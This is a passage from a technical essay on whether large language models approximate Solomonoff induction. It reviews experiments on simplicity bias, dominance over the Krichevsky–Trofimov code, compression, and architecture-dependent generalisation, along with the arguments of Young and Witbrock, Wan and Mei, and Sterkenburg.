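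The researchers gave the models these sequences as text and rescaled the probabilities of the three digits to add up to 1. They then scored each model on whether its losses depend on program length in the same way as the mixture's losses. A score of 0 matches the mixture, and a score of 1 matches a predictor that ignores program length. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the one with 27 billion parameters. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion parameters to 1.63 at 31 billion.

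Adding a space after each digit also changed the results. The Qwen trend disappeared in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and one Gemma model's score fell from 2.47 to −1.74. Zenil and colleagues conclude that model size has no established effect on the score. This is a reason for caution about the older finding that larger GPT-3 variants favour simplicity more, which comes from a single model family. On the web, "0101" and "0 1 0 1" may well appear in different kinds of document, so a predictor that had conditioned exactly on web text could also treat them differently. The sensitivity to spaces therefore doesn't count against the analogy.

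### A test of dominance

The same study tests whether the models share a universal mixture's protection against large losses. It uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which, much like Carnap's rules, predicts each digit from its frequency so far, starting with half an imaginary observation of each digit. On any sequence, a mixture that gives KT a weight of 0.1 loses at most log2 10 = 3.32 bits more than KT does.

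After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Over 256 digits, the gap settled between about 7 and 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit. For three others it kept growing with the number of digits n, at rates roughly between n^0.26 and n^0.59.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the researchers' choice of 0.1 as the weight. A Solomonoff prior only has to give KT some positive weight, and if its code word for KT has 40 bits, it may trail KT by 40 bits. The median result after 24 digits is therefore compatible with a Solomonoff prior on some machine, as are the three gaps that settled. The growing gaps are better evidence against the comparison, because no universal mixture can fall behind KT without limit, but a test of 256 digits cannot show that the growth never stops.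 The rescaling also makes the results harder to interpret, since the three models whose gaps settled had put the most probability on tokens other than the three digits.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could produce a model's predictions. In 80 of 91 runs, no weighting could, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. A genuine Solomonoff prior would also fail this test, because it gives every finite string a positive probability, including strings that none of these programs prints. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that any model not confined to their class must fail.

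The study also includes a neural network trained only on samples from the class. It trailed KT by 112.4 bits and was still losing 5.1 bits per step. The training sequences all followed exact rules, so the network probably learned to make confident predictions even where no rule applied. A Bayesian mixture with some weight on KT would have shifted to KT after a few such errors.

### Compression

A language model can compress text losslessly if an arithmetic coder uses its probabilities, as Delétang and colleagues describe in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the length of the compressed file as a computable upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. The bound holds, up to a small constant, for a reference machine that already contains the model.

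On an ordinary machine, the program must also contain the model. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 216 billion bits, about 200 times the largest compiler constant that Hutter called reasonable. If the model compresses text to 1 bit per character, a page of 12,000 characters shrinks from 96,000 bits to 12,000, but adding the model brings the total to about 216 billion. At the same rate, the web corpus of 12.5 trillion characters compresses to 12.5 trillion bits, and the model adds less than 2 per cent, so the total is still much shorter than the uncompressed text.

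Zenil and colleagues object that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff-like prediction, because a compressor can compress well by exploiting repetition and frequencies without finding the program that generated a sequence. They illustrate this with bit sequences generated by 48 hidden rules. Each predictor received 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. Context-tree weighting, a standard statistical method, had a loss of 0.81 per bit, against 6.89 for a small transformer, yet both predicted only about 54 per cent of the later bits correctly.

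Predictors that searched a list of 11,250 possible rules did better than the transformer. Weighting the rules by program length gave 65 per cent accuracy, and weighting all compatible rules equally gave 75 per cent. The comparison favours these predictors because their list included the correct rule, while the transformer had only the 16 bits to learn from. It supports the narrower point that a model can reach low loss without extrapolating successfully. It does not support weighting by length, which did worse here than equal weighting.

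### Different networks, same training data

Mészáros and colleagues trained five kinds of network on small artificial languages. In one language, every string follows two rules, as in aaabbb. The numbers of a's and b's must match, and all the a's must come first. They then gave the networks prompts that break the second rule, such as bbaab. A network can still obey the first rule by adding one more a.

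| Network | Test loss | Both rules, ordinary prompts | Equal numbers, rule-breaking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |

Random guessing would satisfy the equal-numbers rule on 15 per cent of the rule-breaking prompts. A fifth network, which was linear, failed to learn the language. The other four ranked differently on other languages. For example, the LSTM, an older type of network, did better than the transformer when the task was to keep the number of a's even.

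These networks had learned the same language almost equally well but continued the unfamiliar prompts differently. As the previous section explained, a designer can make two universal machines disagree at the end of a text. Here the disagreement arose without design, from ordinary differences between architectures and from chance, since the results varied considerably between five training runs of the same architecture. The experiment used small networks and artificial languages, so it doesn't measure such differences in models trained on web text.

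Mészáros and colleagues also define an ideal predictor for this situation. It weights each hypothesis by its prior weight times the probability it gave to the training data, then averages the hypotheses' continuations of the prompt. The prompt does not change the weights, so each hypothesis must specify a continuation even for a prompt to which it assigns zero probability. Many hypotheses can agree on all the training data and disagree about how to continue such a prompt, so the prediction depends on the prior weights no matter how much training data there is. Mészáros and colleagues choose weights of 2^(-K) so that simple rules prevail, which makes the predictor depend on a reference machine again.

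### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. It first argues that neural networks can simulate any Turing machine. A recurrent network needs only 1,058 neurons to simulate a universal one. The second argument relies on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random parameters already contains smaller networks that would learn a given task well on their own. Training might then strengthen the useful smaller networks, much as Bayes' rule raises the weight of successful hypotheses.

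These arguments show that a network could represent many hypotheses, but not that it weights them as a Solomonoff prior does. Averaging the parameters of several networks does not generally average their predictions, although Young and Witbrock also suggest that it could produce a mixture of the networks' programs. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal neurons in a different order, and averaging their parameters may produce a network that computes a different function.

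Young and Witbrock discuss contrary evidence too. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but worse on tasks that need more powerful computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of a universal Turing machine. This is a more direct test than training on web text, because a predictor minimises expected loss by matching the distribution of those outputs. Transformers were often the best of the networks on sequences no longer than those in training, but often the worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock think these transformers' position encoding may be responsible, since the networks had never encountered positions beyond 256.

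As an alternative, Young and Witbrock suggest that transformers resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. Finite-state automata can do much less than general programs. For example, a short program can print ones at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with zeros elsewhere, but no finite-state automaton can.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim that training approximates the Solomonoff prior and next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They base this on programs that each contain a trained model, a compressed text and a random seed. Each program decompresses the text and then runs the model to continue it. Adding up 2^(-length) over these programs gives a lower bound on the Solomonoff prior, and the bound rises as the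 model's loss falls.

Zenil and colleagues reply that a rising lower bound need not come close to the full prior, which includes all the programs that don't use the model. A later version of Wan and Mei's argument states this closeness as an assumption. The original formulas make the assumption hard to accept. They use two extra bits per token, so after t tokens the lower bound is at least 4^t times smaller than the probability the model assigns to the text. A Solomonoff prior on a machine with the model built in is smaller than that probability by at most a constant factor, so the gap between the lower bound and the prior grows exponentially. Standard arithmetic coding needs only about two extra bits for the whole text, which would remove most of the gap. But once the next-token probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the construction returns the model's own predictions, and it is still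 unknown whether those resemble the full prior's predictions.

Wan and Mei also move the trained parameters into the universal machine so the programs no longer have to contain them. This turns what the model learned from a corpus into a change of machine. Young and Witbrock leave for future work the question of how much training is part of induction and how much it resembles choosing a machine with short codes for the corpus's patterns. For exact conditioning, both descriptions lead to the same predictions after the first new symbol, so comparing predictions could not show which description is right.

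Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor can count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because one can choose a universal machine that imitates only that predictor within a given limit on program length and running time. A program that gives every bit a probability of one half would then qualify equally with a language model. The objection applies to Wan and Mei, who choose the machine after training the model. It has less force against experiments like those of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which fix the machine first and measure how closely a network matches it.

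Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal is a useful guide. No computable approximation keeps the guarantee of reliability, and the theory gives no way to tell which approximations do better in the short run. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to "include as many hypotheses as possible."

### How training differs from conditioning

If two hypotheses predict a corpus equally well, exact conditioning leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, and both contribute to later predictions. Training instead produces a single set of parameters, and the network can reach a low loss on the corpus without preserving that ratio or even representing both hypotheses.

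Exact conditioning also treats the corpus and the prompt alike, as successive parts of one sequence. In a language model, training on the corpus changes the parameters, while the prompt normally affects only the calculations that use them. Young and Witbrock therefore propose separate hypotheses for training and for use. A model could approximate Bayesian learning well in one stage and poorly in the other.

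A language model also loses much of its training corpus. The model in the earlier example has 216 billion bits, about 1/460 of the web corpus's 10^14 bits. A program with the corpus on a side tape could copy any passage, however rare, using about 83 bits, whereas a language model may retain almost nothing of a page that appeared once.

*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) applies Solomonoff's convergence theorem to an ideal learner that only hears or reads a language. By the theorem, the learner's predictions converge to the truth, though it may not recover the grammar. No such theorem covers a trained language model. Because the model's predictions are computable, Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which they never converge to the truth.
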